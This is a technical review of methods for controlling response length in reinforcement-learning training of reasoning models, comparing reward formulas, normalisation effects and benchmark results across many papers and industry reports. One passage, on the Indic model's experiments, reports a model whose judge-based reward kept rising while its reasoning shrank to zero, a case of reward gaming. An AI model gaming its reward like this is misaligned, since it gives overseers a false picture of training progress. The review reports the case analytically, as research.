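At 1.5B parameters, LEAD's accuracy advantage is fairly secure. It averaged 52.9% over three runs, compared with 50.8% for DRPO, the strongest rival. At 7B, its 1.2-point lead over DRPO could be chance. Two released 7B models trained with variants of Laser were more accurate than LEAD and gave shorter responses. They scored 68.7% with 3,989 tokens and 68.2% with 3,780, compared with LEAD's 65.2% with 4,417. Their developers trained them on more problems and with a 16,000-token cap.

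The adaptive weights matter less. Wei and colleagues also tried lowering the length weight linearly from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first 50 steps. With one run per figure, this schedule scored 54.0% after 300 steps, against 53.5% for the adaptive weights, and 52.3% after 450 steps, against 53.9%.

PALU and LEAD both report an "accuracy-efficiency score", but the scores aren't comparable because PALU multiplies a relative loss of accuracy by five and LEAD multiplies it by ten. LEAD's 7B model scores −0.11 by its own formula and would score +0.11 by PALU's.

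### What normalisation does to the multiplier

The methods feed length into GRPO in different ways:

| Method | What the reward contains | Normalisation | Does λ cancel in all-correct groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACONIC | Correctness minus λ times the excess length | Combined, within the group | Yes |
| LEASH | The same, but with no penalty on wrong answers | Combined, within the group | Yes |
| PALU | Correctness within the question's limit | Within the group | There is no λ |
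| LEAD | Correctness and length separately | Each within the group, then the sum over the batch | No |

LEASH's length penalty has no effect on wrong answers, because they already earn −1 and the software raises any lower reward to −1. LACONIC does penalise wrong answers that exceed the length budget, so λ cancels in its all-wrong groups as well.

In LACONIC, the cancellation makes fine adjustments of λ less effective. If the budget is 2,000 tokens and a group has eight right answers, seven within budget and one of 2,400 tokens, the long answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001. The pressure disappears only when λ is zero or extremely close to it. If four of the eight answers are instead wrong and within budget, the same long answer gets +0.97 with λ at 0.1 and almost exactly +1 with λ at 0.001. On easy questions, λ therefore works like a switch, and it may stay on for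 many steps after the average length has met the budget. The harm is limited because responses within the budget incur no length penalty.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies a related problem in training with several constraints. When the rewards share one standard deviation, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of all the other terms. Normalising each term separately before applying the multipliers made the multipliers steadier in practice. A multiplier then no longer sets the penalty per token, but feedback only requires that a larger λ reliably shorten responses.

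By that standard, LACONIC works in the settings its developers tried. Training was stable with four budgets on DeepScaleR, and varying the step size tenfold changed final accuracy by less than a point. The runs lasted 300 steps and used a small model, so they can't rule out the late collapses that Lee and colleagues saw with other penalties.

The convergence proof adds little reassurance. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026), a paper on control problems, notes that alternating updates of this kind converge if, roughly, some policy meets the limits with room to spare. Liu and colleagues assume considerably more, because their proof requires each step to find the best possible model for the current λ. LACONIC instead takes one GRPO step on rewards that normalisation has already distorted.

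The proof also assumes that the best model's average length falls smoothly as λ rises. But the clipped penalty gives right answers of 200 and 2,000 tokens the same reward, so λ alone doesn't determine that average. The proof further assumes that some λ at or below its ceiling can meet the budget. This conflicts with the purpose of the ceiling, which is to keep long right answers worth giving. If many questions need 3,900 tokens, the average can stay over budget at every permitted λ.

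Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantee is weak. It limits the accuracy lost through clipping to $B/L_{\max}$, which is 50 percentage points for a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative. PALU and LEAD have no convergence proof, and PALU's limit for a question can keep alternating between tightening and resetting.

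## Choosing which responses and which steps to reinforce

Length weights, budgets and accuracy floors all change the reward. A developer can also change how the model learns from its responses. Some methods train on only some of the responses in each group, and others assign different advantages to different parts of a response.

### Keeping the shortest responses

Shrivastava and colleagues call their method Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO). It samples more responses to each prompt than GRPO would, ranks them, and keeps the best $k$. If $K$ is the set it keeps, the advantages are

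$$A_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}_K(r)}{\operatorname{std}_K(r)} & \text{if } i\in K\\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

One version keeps the shortest responses, right or wrong. Another keeps the ones with the most reward per token. Suppose the model writes eight responses, a right answer earns +1, a wrong one earns −1, and $k$ is 4:

| Response | GRPO | Four shortest | Four best by reward per token |
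|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | +1.29 | +1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, 3,000 | −0.77 | −1 | 0 |
| Right, 4,000 | +1.29 | +1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, 5,000 | −0.77 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, 6,000 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 8,000 | −0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, 9,000 | +1.29 | 0 | +0.58 |
| Wrong, 12,000 | −0.77 | 0 | −1.73 |

The selection rule in the last column keeps the longest failed response because a reward of −1 divided by 12,000 tokens is less negative than the same reward divided by 3,000. That response then receives the largest penalty in the group.

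Keeping the shortest responses does not directly favour them over the discarded ones, because the advantages within the kept set sum to zero. In this example, $S$, the rough measure of pressure on average length, is about −7,000 under GRPO, −2,000 with the four shortest responses and −12,000 with reward per token. Filtering by length mainly stops long correct answers from pulling the average up. It helps most in groups where the long attempts are the ones that succeed, but the extra length may be useful in those groups.

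The results on Phi-4-reasoning fit that account, since GFPO slowed growth but never brought the average below its starting point. The token counts and the first accuracy column are averages over five benchmarks:

| Training | Sampled / kept | Average tokens | Added length removed | Average accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9,500 | – | 69.2 | 64.2 |
| GRPO | 8 / 8 | 13,000 | 0% | 72.1 | 72.4 |
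| GFPO, shortest | 8 / 6 | 12,900 | 5% | 72.7 | 69.2 |
| GFPO, shortest | 16 / 8 | 12,000 | 30% | 73.4 | 70.2 |
| GFPO, shortest | 24 / 4 | 11,000 | 58% | 72.3 | 70.3 |
| GFPO, reward per token | 16 / 8 | 10,200 | 80% | 71.7 | 69.5 |

The paper's headline figures are reductions of 46% to 71% across the five benchmarks for the four shortest of 24, and 71% to 85% for reward per token. These are shares of the length that GRPO had added, not of the whole response:

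$$\frac{L_{\text{GRPO}}-L_{\text{GFPO}}}{L_{\text{GRPO}}-L_{\text{start}}}$$

Averaged over the benchmarks, whole responses became about 15% shorter than GRPO's with the first method and 22% shorter with the second.

Shrivastava and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between GFPO and GRPO. But AIME 2025 is a small test, and all nine GFPO variants scored 1.6 to 3.9 points lower on it than GRPO. The nine comparisons share one GRPO baseline, so they aren't independent, but a small loss on hard questions still seems more likely than none.

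The savings also depend on extra sampling. Keeping six of eight responses barely changed length, and the useful settings sampled two or three times as many responses per prompt as GRPO. Shorter responses partly offset the extra computation. If training lengths resembled test lengths, the four-of-24 run would have generated about 2.5 times as many tokens per step as GRPO by the end of training, and the reward-per-token run about 1.6 times as many. The extra sampling is needed only during training, while the savings continue for as long as people use the model.

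An adaptive version uses the group's average reward to measure a question's difficulty, then keeps four of 16 responses on easy questions, six on medium ones and eight on hard ones. It removed 46% of the added length, compared with 36% for always keeping six, and averaged 72.9% accuracy.

GFPO may not work as well elsewhere. Its GRPO baseline used token-level averaging, which lengthened responses in the *Ring-Zero* experiments, so GFPO may have been undoing growth that a different averaging rule would have prevented. *QLPO* (2026) reports that GFPO made length growth worse in its own setup. Its explanation is that failures can contain more tokens than successes even among the shortest responses, so the update lowers the probability of the short responses as a whole. In the example above, the two kept failures have 8,000 tokens and the two successes 6,000. In the formula for $S$, this imbalance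 counts as pressure towards shorter responses, on the assumption that the lost probability goes to the shorter successes. It could also go to longer responses outside the kept set, which would fit *QLPO*'s result. *QLPO*'s method keeps the balance of right and wrong answers and changes the weights only within each class.

Long responses can also be useful training examples. *LSPO* (2025), which selects responses by length to improve accuracy, keeps the shortest 30% and those between the 65th and 95th percentiles. Training only on intermediate lengths gave the worst results.

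### Training only on successes

On-policy supervised fine-tuning, from Zhao and colleagues, gives correct responses of up to 3,500 tokens a reward of 1 and discards all others, which get 0. They argue that GRPO's drift penalty is unnecessary here because it protects against errors in a learned reward model, whereas their method uses a program to check both correctness and length. They also drop the division by the standard deviation and the subtraction of the group's mean. They think subtracting the mean matters mostly when a model still has to explore, while their models can already reason and only need to favour their shorter solutions.

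If $C$ is the set of responses that earn 1, training then maximises

$$\frac1G\sum_{i\in C}\frac{1}{L_{\text{longest}}}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})$$

where $L_{\text{longest}}$ is the longest response in the batch. This is the ordinary loss for supervised training with its sign reversed, except that the examples are responses the model has just written.

The constant divisor is essential. When Zhao and colleagues divided by each response's own length instead, length and accuracy fell almost to zero after about 250 steps. The formula for $S$ suggests why. If every response is right and within the limit, weights of $1/L_i$ give

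$$S=G-\bar L\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}$$

which is negative unless all the lengths are equal. Responses would therefore keep shrinking after every one had met the limit. With a constant divisor, $S$ is zero and the pressure stops. GRPO is less exposed to this because its advantages sum to zero.

The method is cheap. Compared with ThinkPrune, which uses the same kind of truncation reward, it needed about half the memory and half the time per step, and took about 30% of the time overall. It was also better on both models, averaged over five maths benchmarks:

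| Training | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | 10,178 | 73.3 | 8,199 |
| ThinkPrune | 56.8 | 2,806 | 69.7 | 4,188 |
| Laser | 59.8 | 4,909 | 72.8 | 3,660 |
| On-policy supervised fine-tuning | 59.9 | 2,186 | 72.8 | 2,454 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that much of the complexity in this field, including elaborate rewards, may be unnecessary. The comparison with ThinkPrune supports this conclusion for the optimiser. It is weaker evidence about rewards, because no run adds a more detailed length reward to the simplified objective, and the 3,500-token limit would also shorten responses under plain GRPO. The study's efficiency score, accuracy divided by tokens, is also not very sensitive to lost accuracy. The 7B version of L1 scores 2.86 and the study's method scores 2.97, although L1 is 5.5 points less accurate.

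The method depends on frequently generating fresh responses. When the researchers generated responses for 50 steps' worth of questions at a time, with the same filter, responses shortened only modestly and accuracy fell substantially. The method is also sensitive to sampling temperature. At 0.3 and 0.6, responses became too short and accuracy fell, while at 1.2 and 1.5, training did not converge.

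Dropping failures did not narrow what these models could solve. The 7B model solved 85.7% of questions at least once in repeated attempts, compared with 84.6% before training. But in the Countdown experiments by Samineni and colleagues, a model trained only on its right answers scored far below one trained with GRPO. Training only on successes seems to work better for a model that already has the skill than for one still learning it.

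### Following the answer as it changes

All these methods still give every token in a response the same advantage, whether or not the token was useful. Many researchers object that token count is a poor measure of waste.

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Know When to Stop*. They sorted a 4-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 responses by length and compared right and wrong ones within each fifth. In the shortest fifth, wrong responses contained 14.6 recalculations of earlier numbers per 100 words and right ones contained 4.9, a difference that measuring length alone would not have shown.

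DASH searches each response for intermediate answers, such as a boxed number or "the answer is X", and checks each one against the known answer. These answers divide the response into segments. Each segment gets a positive advantage if it ends in a right answer and a negative advantage if it ends in a wrong one.

Suppose a response reaches the right answer after 3,000 tokens but continues and ends with a wrong one at 9,000. Lee and colleagues call this answer drift. GRPO would discourage all 9,000 tokens. DASH weakly encourages the first 3,000 and discourages the other 6,000, with a penalty that grows to three times its initial size as the segment continues. DASH also gives the whole response slightly more reward than one that never reached the right answer.

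DASH needs no extra model and no extra sampling, but it works only where a program can find and check intermediate answers. Its accuracy gains were modest:

| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
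| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

According to the paper's conclusion, DASH had the best accuracy on AIME 2025, but in the paper's results Dr. GRPO scored 2.8 points higher. DASH should have helped most on this benchmark, because the researchers found the most drift from right to wrong answers there.

A larger gain on Phi-4-reasoning-plus, from 45.4% to 49.5%, is hard to interpret because the baseline is surprisingly low. Shrivastava and colleagues measured essentially the same model at 72.4% and 77.7% on two of the four benchmarks. Further GRPO training may have damaged the model, or a tight response limit may have cut off many answers.

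DASH did not shorten responses, which were 0.03% longer than Dr. GRPO's, even though the model abandoned an approach 41% less often. One reason may be that DASH still gives a positive advantage to a needless re-check that confirms a right answer. It reduces this advantage with each repetition but never makes it negative.

### Estimating what each step contributes

A method that scores every step can also evaluate the reasoning before the first answer. The signal that takes the least computation is the model's own confidence. Step-level Advantage Selection, which Wang and colleagues tested in a 4,000-token window, splits responses at blank lines and measures confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each step. It gives a zero advantage to the least confident 30% of steps in correct responses and the most confident 30% in failed ones, many of which had only reached the token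 limit. It made small gains over GRPO in that window without a second model, but confidence is an indirect measure of a step's value, since a model can assign high probability to a step that contributes nothing.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, try to measure how much the answer depends on a step. They stop the response just before step $n$ and make the model answer immediately, which gives an answer $a_n$. They then briefly retrain a copy of the model so that it becomes unlikely to write that step. The step's credit is the resulting change in confidence in $a_n$:

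$$c_n=\left|\ell_0(a_n\mid h_n)-\ell_{-n}(a_n\mid h_n)\right|$$

where $h_n$ is the question and all the reasoning before the step, and $\ell_0$ and $\ell_{-n}$ are the average log-probabilities per token under the original and retrained models. A large change suggests that the model was relying on the computation behind that step.

Scoring steps this way takes a lot of computation. The researchers scored the steps of 1,000 correct responses for each model, and each step required five parameter updates. If a response averaged 100 steps, that would be half a million updates per model. To avoid repeating the procedure during reinforcement learning, they labelled the top 40% of steps as important and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels. Even so, the predictor is larger than the smaller of the two models they trained.

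The training method IGPO uses Arora and Zanette's reward with a strength of 0.15 and changes the advantages only in correct responses. If the advantage is positive, unimportant steps get 70% of it in the 1.5B model and 50% in the 7B model. If it is negative, it is set to zero for important steps. This protection rarely applies, because in a group of 16, a correct response can have a negative advantage under this reward only when at least 15 are correct. In most groups, therefore, IGPO works by reinforcing unimportant steps less.

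Averaged over six maths benchmarks, the results were:

| Training | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 7,754 | 69.4 | 6,557 |
| Arora and Zanette's reward | 62.2 | 4,046 | 73.7 | 4,233 |
| AttnPO, which scores steps by attention | 61.8 | 3,114 | 73.1 | 2,922 |
| IGPO | 62.9 | 3,319 | 73.9 | 2,491 |

The 7B result is the strongest evidence for step credit. The model used 41% fewer tokens than with the same kind of reward alone, with no loss of average accuracy. On AIME 2024, however, IGPO scored 56.3%, below the plain reward's 58.5%. Attributing the saving to step credit with confidence would require a comparison that holds the penalty strength and the amount of training fixed. In a smaller experiment that did fix the training settings, retraining gave better labels than perturbing the text of a step, leading to shorter responses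 with similar accuracy.

### Penalising by the role of a passage

Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, adjust the penalty on each passage according to its function. A simple text classifier, trained on 300 examples, labels each passage as reasoning, execution of a calculation, revision, or some combination. Their method, PCRS, builds on DECS, which penalises tokens in a correct response that come after the reasoning needed for the answer. PCRS cuts that penalty by 10% for reasoning passages, leaves it unchanged for execution and revision, and raises it by 10% for passages that repeat an earlier sentence exactly.

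The classifier takes very little compute to run and isn't needed after training. It is weakest at detecting revision, where much of the suspected waste lies, and found only 44% of revision passages in one test. About two-thirds of training tokens had more than one label, and the method averages the penalties for those labels.

On 1,379 questions, PCRS shortened responses by 3.1%, from 7,188 tokens to 6,963, while accuracy stayed at 62.1%. The share of questions solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 86.1% to 87.7%. Penalising repeated sentences alone had almost no effect on length.

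It isn't clear why responses got shorter, since apart from the repetition rule PCRS only makes the penalty milder. The raw rewards changed by at most about 0.01, but training then normalised them within each group, which can magnify tiny differences. The gain may also be partly chance, since Chen and colleagues' confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs. Another setting with the same reduction for reasoning passages averaged 7,155 tokens, almost as many as DECS.

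### Whether finer credit replaces counting tokens

The objection to token counts is partly right. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, in selected AIME 2024 responses, GRPO with a length penalty hardly changed how often the model returned to an answer it had already reached. Training on correct responses edited to contain fewer of these returns made them less frequent, and most of the reduction in tokens came from the text after the answer first appeared.

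Crude pressure to shorten responses can also remove text that isn't needed. Shrivastava and colleagues had GPT-4o label the sentences in AIME 2025 responses by function. GRPO had increased the average verification in a response from 1,900 tokens to 3,100, and training on only the eight shortest of 24 responses reduced it to 2,300. Text that developed solutions grew from 6,500 tokens to 8,300 with GRPO, but was only 6,600 with the shortest-response filter. The parts that restated the problem and gave the final answer hardly changed. In one pair of responses, the GRPO model calculated the same triangle's area six times, while the model trained on reward per token calculated it once.

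Finer credit assignment has so far mostly directed length pressure rather than replaced it. IGPO still uses a length penalty, PCRS adjusts one, and step selection by confidence relies on a short training window. DASH with Dr. GRPO has no explicit length penalty, and it did not shorten responses. With ordinary GRPO, removing DASH's growing penalty on long wrong segments lowered its average accuracy from 57.5% to 55.3%, below that of GRPO without DASH.

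Step scores can also undervalue checking. IGPO's labels come only from responses that ended in a right answer, where a check that found no mistake may seem unnecessary. Checking might catch an error that would have made another response wrong, but a score based only on correct responses can't reflect that benefit.

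## Length control in large training runs

Most experiments on length penalties use models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and a few hundred training steps on maths problems. In 2026, several developers of much larger models described their own length control in technical reports. These reports seldom include a run that changes only the length control, so they are better evidence of which methods developers choose than of how well those methods work. Such runs are probably rare because training at this scale is expensive. Xiaomi, for example, spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger of its two MiMo-V2.6 models.

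### Xiaomi's penalty on long successes

The two models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) have 1.02 trillion and 310 billion parameters. Xiaomi trained them mainly as agents that write code, run tools and read the results over many turns. Each training step used 16 responses to each of 1,568 prompts.

The length penalty applies only to right answers, and only if the share of right answers in the group is above a threshold. It compares each right answer with a reference length $L^\star$, which is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the group's right answers:

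$$\tilde r_i=r_i-X\left[\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{L_i/L^\star-1-\delta}{s-\delta},\,0,\,1\right)\right]^{\gamma}$$

Here $\delta$ is the excess over the reference length allowed without penalty, $s$ is the excess at which the penalty stops growing, and $X$ is the largest possible deduction. With an exponent $\gamma$ above 1, the penalty grows slowly at first.

Xiaomi's account doesn't give values for these parameters, so the following example uses invented ones. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the reference is the median, $\delta$ is 0.25, $s$ is 1.25, $\gamma$ is 2 and $X$ is 0.4. Five of eight responses are right, with a median length of 60,000 tokens:

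| Response | Excess over the median | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 tokens | None | 1 | +0.43 | +0.38 |
| Right, 90,000 | 50% | 0.975 | +0.40 | +0.38 |
| Right, 150,000 | 150% | 0.6 | +0.03 | +0.38 |
| Wrong, 30,000, 70,000 and 160,000 | Not applicable | 0 | −0.57 | −0.63 |

Training barely encourages the longest right answer but doesn't discourage it. If only four of the eight answers had been right, the group would have missed the threshold and no answer would have lost any reward. If seven had been right and only the longest had lost 0.4, its advantage would have been about −0.23. The threshold exempts hard questions from the penalty, but the penalty still applies in the groups where right answers are most likely to get negative advantages.

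Two other choices limit that harm. To compute advantages, Xiaomi's formulas subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so $X$ keeps its size in every group. Xiaomi also filters out groups in which every response passes or every response fails. The margin $\delta$ keeps the relative penalty from rewarding trivial differences in length. Once all the right answers are within 25% of the median, none is penalized, so the model gains nothing by making an answer two tokens shorter than the rest.

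The penalty counts only tokens that the model generates, which is important for agents. In one training run in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, the average trajectory (everything after the prompt) grew from 53,700 tokens to 62,000. The number of tokens the model generated rose only from 9,100 to 10,100, and the rest were output from its search tools. A penalty on total length would mostly have penalized the model for the search output it read. The report cautions that these trends describe the contents of the training batches and may not reflect a change on any given task.

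### How else Xiaomi slowed growth

Xiaomi says the penalty improves generalisation and curbs token growth, but doesn't describe a run without it. Two other parts of the training also affect length.

Xiaomi chose an averaging rule to keep response length from growing too quickly. The rule adds up the terms for all tokens in a group and divides by the group's total number of tokens. Every token within a group counts equally, as in DAPO, but a question with very long responses has no more influence on the batch than one with short responses. The rule may also weaken the spillover from hard questions to easy ones, because hard questions tend to have the longest responses.

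The other is a language-model grader that compares all the attempts at a programming task and ranks those that passed the tests. It favours precise changes that do no more than the task requires. Training then moves positive advantage from the worse solutions to the better ones. The total stays the same, as it does with DRPO's weights, until training applies a cap and finally subtracts the mean.

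Xiaomi tested the grader separately, on the smaller model with only programming tasks. Without it, the number of turns and the total length grew rapidly, more responses hit the length limit, and the pass rate stopped improving reliably. With it, the number of turns stayed roughly stable, length grew gradually, and the pass rate kept rising through step 52. This suggests that some length inflation in agents comes from poor working habits, which a grader can discourage without counting tokens. But grading used 12.7% of the compute in the larger model's run.

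Neither measure was meant to make responses shorter than they were before training. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the larger model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run, and token use generally rose with it.

### Budgets that stay fixed and budgets that shrink

Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi k1.5, changed its approach to length in 2026. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), models trained under rigid token budgets often failed to use extra tokens when later given them, and fell back on truncated reasoning even on hard problems. The report calls this length overfitting.

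Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between two kinds of training every $m$ steps. In the unrestricted phase, the reward depends only on the task. In the budget phase, a response earns

$$\tilde r_i=\begin{cases}r_i & \text{if } \bar r<a \text{ or } L_i\le b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\bar r$ is the model's average accuracy on the question, $a$ is an accuracy threshold and $b$ is the question's token budget. The budget is a percentile of the lengths of the model's right answers at the start of training, and it never changes. Kimi k1.5 had also taken reward away from long wrong answers, but Toggle doesn't.

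Toggle reduced Kimi K2 Thinking's output by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on scores. Training only on maths and programming also shortened responses to general knowledge and science questions. The published comparison is between the model before and after this training, so it doesn't show how much Toggle's alternation contributed.

On questions the model usually gets right, the unrestricted phase seems mostly to pause the pressure to be brief rather than reverse it. Suppose seven of eight responses are correct and one of those seven is over budget. Moonshot subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the long correct response gets an advantage of −0.75 in the budget phase and only +0.125 in the unrestricted phase. If the model learns to reason at length again, it probably does so from harder questions.

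In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea to train ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter model that judges computer programs. When ARBITER flags a possible bug, it has to produce an input that makes the program fail. Over 50 steps without length control, its median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens, and the share of attempts that the software abandoned, nearly always because they ran out of time, rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. Training ignored abandoned attempts, so the model was not penalized for its slowest responses.

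ARBITER's penalty subtracts 0.6 from a response's reward if the response earned at least 0.9, at least a quarter of the group shares the top reward, and the response is longer than the upper quartile of lengths among those top responses. A long success therefore keeps at least 0.3, while a failed search for a bug earns at most 0.2.

| Method | Which questions | Length that a right answer may reach | Most that a longer one can lose |
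|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6 | Share of right answers above a threshold | A percentile of the current right answers, plus a margin | $X$, reached gradually |
| Toggle | Average accuracy at or above a threshold | A percentile of the right answers at the start of training | The whole reward |
| ARBITER | At least a quarter of the group shares the top reward | The upper quartile of the current top responses | 0.6, all at once |

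All three companies penalise length only in successful responses, leave out questions that the model rarely solves, and judge length against successful responses to the same question. Their agreement gives some support to penalising only correct answers, although one company borrowed from another and none tested a penalty on wrong answers.

The methods differ in when the pressure to shorten responses stops. With Toggle, it stops once every response fits the original budget, and with Xiaomi's margin, once the correct answers have similar lengths. ARBITER has neither safeguard, and its quartile cutoff shifts as responses get shorter, so roughly the longest quarter of the top responses lose 0.6 however short they have all become.

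For example, if all eight responses in a group earn 1, the rewards for the two longest drop to 0.4. If training divides by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, those two get advantages of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. A deduction of 0.06 instead of 0.6 would give the same advantages.

### What happened when the penalty stayed on

In a comparison run, Deng and colleagues kept this penalty on at every step. The median response fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200 and then to 12,900. The model performed best in the middle:

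| Median length | Mean reward | Faulty programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| 17,200 tokens | 0.777 | 62.3% |
| 12,900 tokens | 0.755 | 59.1% |

Over the run, the median number of turns fell from ten to seven, so the model was also testing programs less. By the end, only 1.1% of attempts were abandoned. The early shortening had therefore removed most of the wasted computation, and further shortening saved tokens by cutting useful work. This is the expected effect of a quartile that keeps moving down.

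Deng and colleagues responded by switching the penalty on and off in phases. They compared a phased run with a run from the same checkpoint that had no length control. The phased run had shorter responses and fewer timeouts, and it avoided the late fall in reward seen in the other run. They didn't directly compare phases with a penalty that was always on. The decline from 62.3% to 59.1% occurred in a single run and may have had other causes. A fixed budget or a margin might also have prevented it.

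### Three penalties on unseen reasoning

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, faced a harder version of the problem. They were developing a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages at the company Gnani.AI. In an experimental branch that they didn't release, a second model compared responses and the reward came from its judgements. The judge saw only the final answers, so nothing in its score kept the length of the reasoning in check. They tried three remedies:

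| Length reward | Result |
|---|---|
| A bonus for the shortest reasoning | Average reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero |
| A target, with a penalty on either side | Reasoning became 60% shorter, and the AIME score fell by more than 25 points |
| A penalty only above a generous budget | Kept, because it preserved the quality of answers as the judge scored them |

When the shortest reasoning earned a bonus, the judge's score kept improving while the reasoning disappeared. A developer watching only the reward would have thought the run was going well. Because the bonus goes to the shortest reasoning in each group, it keeps favouring shorter reasoning until no response contains any. On hard maths problems, a correctness reward would probably have counteracted this, because a model that stops reasoning gets more answers wrong. A judge of conversational answers may give similar scores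 with or without reasoning.

Raj and colleagues conclude that a two-sided length target pulls responses towards it, and recommend penalising length only outside a permitted range. LACONIC's penalty is also one-sided. After 20 steps of training against the judge, presumably with the one-sided penalty, the model's average on maths tests had risen by 2.7 points, so the penalty evidently did far less damage than the two-sided target.

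An earlier branch of the same project also limited the effects of GRPO's normalisation by setting a floor of 0.05 on the standard deviation it divides by. In an all-correct group with two answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens and a length weight of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, this would reduce the advantages from ±1 to ±0.2. With answers of 1,000 and 1,002 tokens, it would reduce them to ±0.0002. The length weight would then affect the size of the advantages on easy questions again. But the developers had switched off the length term in that branch, so they tested the floor only with other rewards.

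### Shortening the examples instead of the reward

*Ring-Zero* used self-distillation to shorten responses and did not include length in the reward. It argues that length penalties are too passive because they leave the model to find its own way to shorter responses. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, its developers sampled several responses to each question from the trained model and kept the shortest correct one. They then had the model remove passages it identified as redundant, and trained the original base model on the edited responses. Self-distillation also reduced numerical differences between the software used to generate responses and the software used for training. These differences had been making long runs unstable.

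Reinforcement learning then resumed with averaging within each response. Accuracy rose throughout:

| Stage of the trillion-parameter model | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First reinforcement learning | 84.2 | 66.2 |
| Self-distillation | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| Second reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 78.1 |

On AIME problems that this model and four others all solved, it averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half the average of any other model. This is good evidence that the whole procedure produces short responses, but the main results don't include token counts for these three stages, so the contribution of self-distillation is unclear.

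Zhao and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they trained on large batches of pre-generated short responses. *Ring-Zero* kept its accuracy, perhaps because it restarted from the base model and followed the distillation with more reinforcement learning. Its developers still call the procedure a "heuristic workaround" and think a better method would optimise quality and length in a single objective.

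### Letting the user choose the length

A developer can also train one model to work at several lengths and leave the choice to the user. L1, which Aggarwal and Welleck introduced in March 2025, puts a target of $n$ tokens in the prompt and rewards the model for meeting it:

$$r=c-\alpha\,|L-n|$$

where $c$ is again the reward for correctness. If $\alpha$ is 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, whether the response is too long or too short. L1's reward is two-sided, like the one that failed in the Indic model, but the target varies from prompt to prompt, so the model learns to follow the instruction instead of settling at one length. The drawback is that users seldom know how many tokens a question needs.

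Models released in 2026 usually offer several levels of reasoning effort. *Ring-Zero* describes three modes, which were created in the last stage of training. The developers sorted questions by difficulty and gave each group its own system prompt and a limit of 4,000, 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. They therefore trained the low setting only on easy questions, so how the model handles hard questions at that setting depends on how well this training generalises.

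Combining the levels also reduced the model's best performance. With the same extended context window, the highest setting scored 91.4% on AIME 2026, down from 93.2% before this stage. On the February 2026 HMMT, the score fell from 81.0% to 78.4%. The developers attribute the declines to a shortage of very long training examples and interference from the shorter settings.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a finer control. The prompt contains an effort level from 1 to 100, and the length penalty in training shrinks exponentially as the level rises, so the user in effect chooses the length weight. An exponential scale makes sense because the useful weights can vary widely between questions. If the penalty halved every ten levels, for example, it would be about a thousand times smaller at level 100 than at level 1.

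Dividing by the group's standard deviation could easily defeat such a design. All responses in a group share an effort level, so when all of them are correct, the level would cancel out just as a fixed length weight does. On easy questions, the model would then face the same pressure to be brief at level 100 as at level 1.

Closed models have similar effort settings. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counted roughly five or six for each of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the reward formulas, length weights or token limits behind their settings, so it is unknown whether they use length penalties, separate limits for each level, training on shortened examples or some combination. The companies also don't share a common scale, so "high" effort from one may mean far more tokens than "high" from another.

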